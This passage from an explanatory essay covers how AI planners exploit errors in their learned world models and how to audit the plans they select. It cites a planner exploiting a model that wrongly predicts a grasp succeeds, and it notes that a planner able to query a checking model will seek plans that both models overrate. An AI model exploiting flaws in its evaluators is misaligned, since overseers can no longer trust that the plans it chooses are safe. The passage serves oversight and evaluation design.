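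Unlike the other remedies, carrying out a plan in stages and measuring after each one provides real-world data for correcting the model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a model that wrongly predicted a cube would stick to a robot's arm even when the grasp missed, and a planner that exploited this error. The researchers ran the planner, recorded its failures, and retrained the model and the planner. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83 to 89 per cent with one model and from 67 to 85 per cent with another. They say it is still an open question when the exploitation comes back.

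Carrying out a plan in stages protects people only if a failure shows early and does little harm. If the grid schedule overuses the old transformers, Monday's readings may look fine even though a transformer fails on Thursday. The planner has some tendency to produce plans like this, because earlier measurements have had no chance to correct an error that shows only late in a plan.

### An extra credibility factor

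None of NASA's factors for grading results directly covers how people or a planner chose the case. The use assessment comes closest, but it compares the proposed plan with earlier plans and tested conditions. A schedule could resemble earlier ones in every listed respect even if a planner had picked it as the best of a million candidates.

Several of the remedies, including re-checks with a separate model and tests of winning plans, produce evidence that an assessor could grade. Ma and Zhao call tests of winning plans a selection-aware audit. Auditors repeatedly draw a pool of candidates, let the model choose one, and measure only that one. On three design problems where the true value of every candidate was known, the audit results tracked how well the model performed in a real search, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 when the budget was large. The correlation for the usual measure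 of average accuracy fell as low as 0.33. The audits also need far fewer tests than random sampling. By the same arithmetic as for Drug A's low-risk patients, 300 winners without a failure would show that fewer than about 1 per cent fail. A team testing random plans could need about 300,000 tests to show the same for winners from pools of 1,000.

The other remedies fit elsewhere in the schemes. Limits on how far ahead the planner can plan and on the kinds of plans it can write belong in the permissible use. Officials can make staged execution a condition of approval. A penalty is part of the planner's design, and auditing the plans the planner selects would show whether the penalty works.

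The levels below are an illustration in NASA's style and come from no standard. Each level also requires everything in the levels beneath it.

| Level | Illustrative factor: selection of the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody recorded how the planner chose the plan |
| 1 | The team recorded how the planner searched, how many plans the model scored and how many the checker rejected, and described the likely overrating |
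| 2 | A second model, built from different data and hidden from the planner, also approved the chosen plan |
| 3 | People carried out winners of equally wide searches on a representative system, and few enough of them failed |
| 4 | People did the same on the real system, in the conditions of the proposed use and since the last change to planner or model. Outsiders also tried to find unsafe plans that the checker approves |

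The clause about changes follows Ma and Zhao, who argue that an audit is valid only for one trained model and one set of candidates, and no longer holds when either changes. The second model has to stay hidden from the planner, because a planner that can query it will soon search for plans that both models overrate. For the same reason, developers shouldn't train the planner on the re-check results and then keep treating the second model as independent.

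If the grid operator's staff wrote the plans of the past four years, the heat-wave schedule would get level 1. It could reach level 2 within the five days if the neighbouring grid ran the schedule through its own model. If the AI planner had written all 208 weekly plans and none had failed, the operator could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1.4 per cent of the plans the planner selects fail in ordinary weeks. That might earn level 3, but level 4 would require plans the planner had selected for weeks at 41 °C.

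The water ministry has never carried out a plan that a planner found by searching, so it could reach level 2 at most. If it tried the reform in one river basin and the trial succeeded, that one success would rule out only a failure rate above 95 per cent, at the same confidence.
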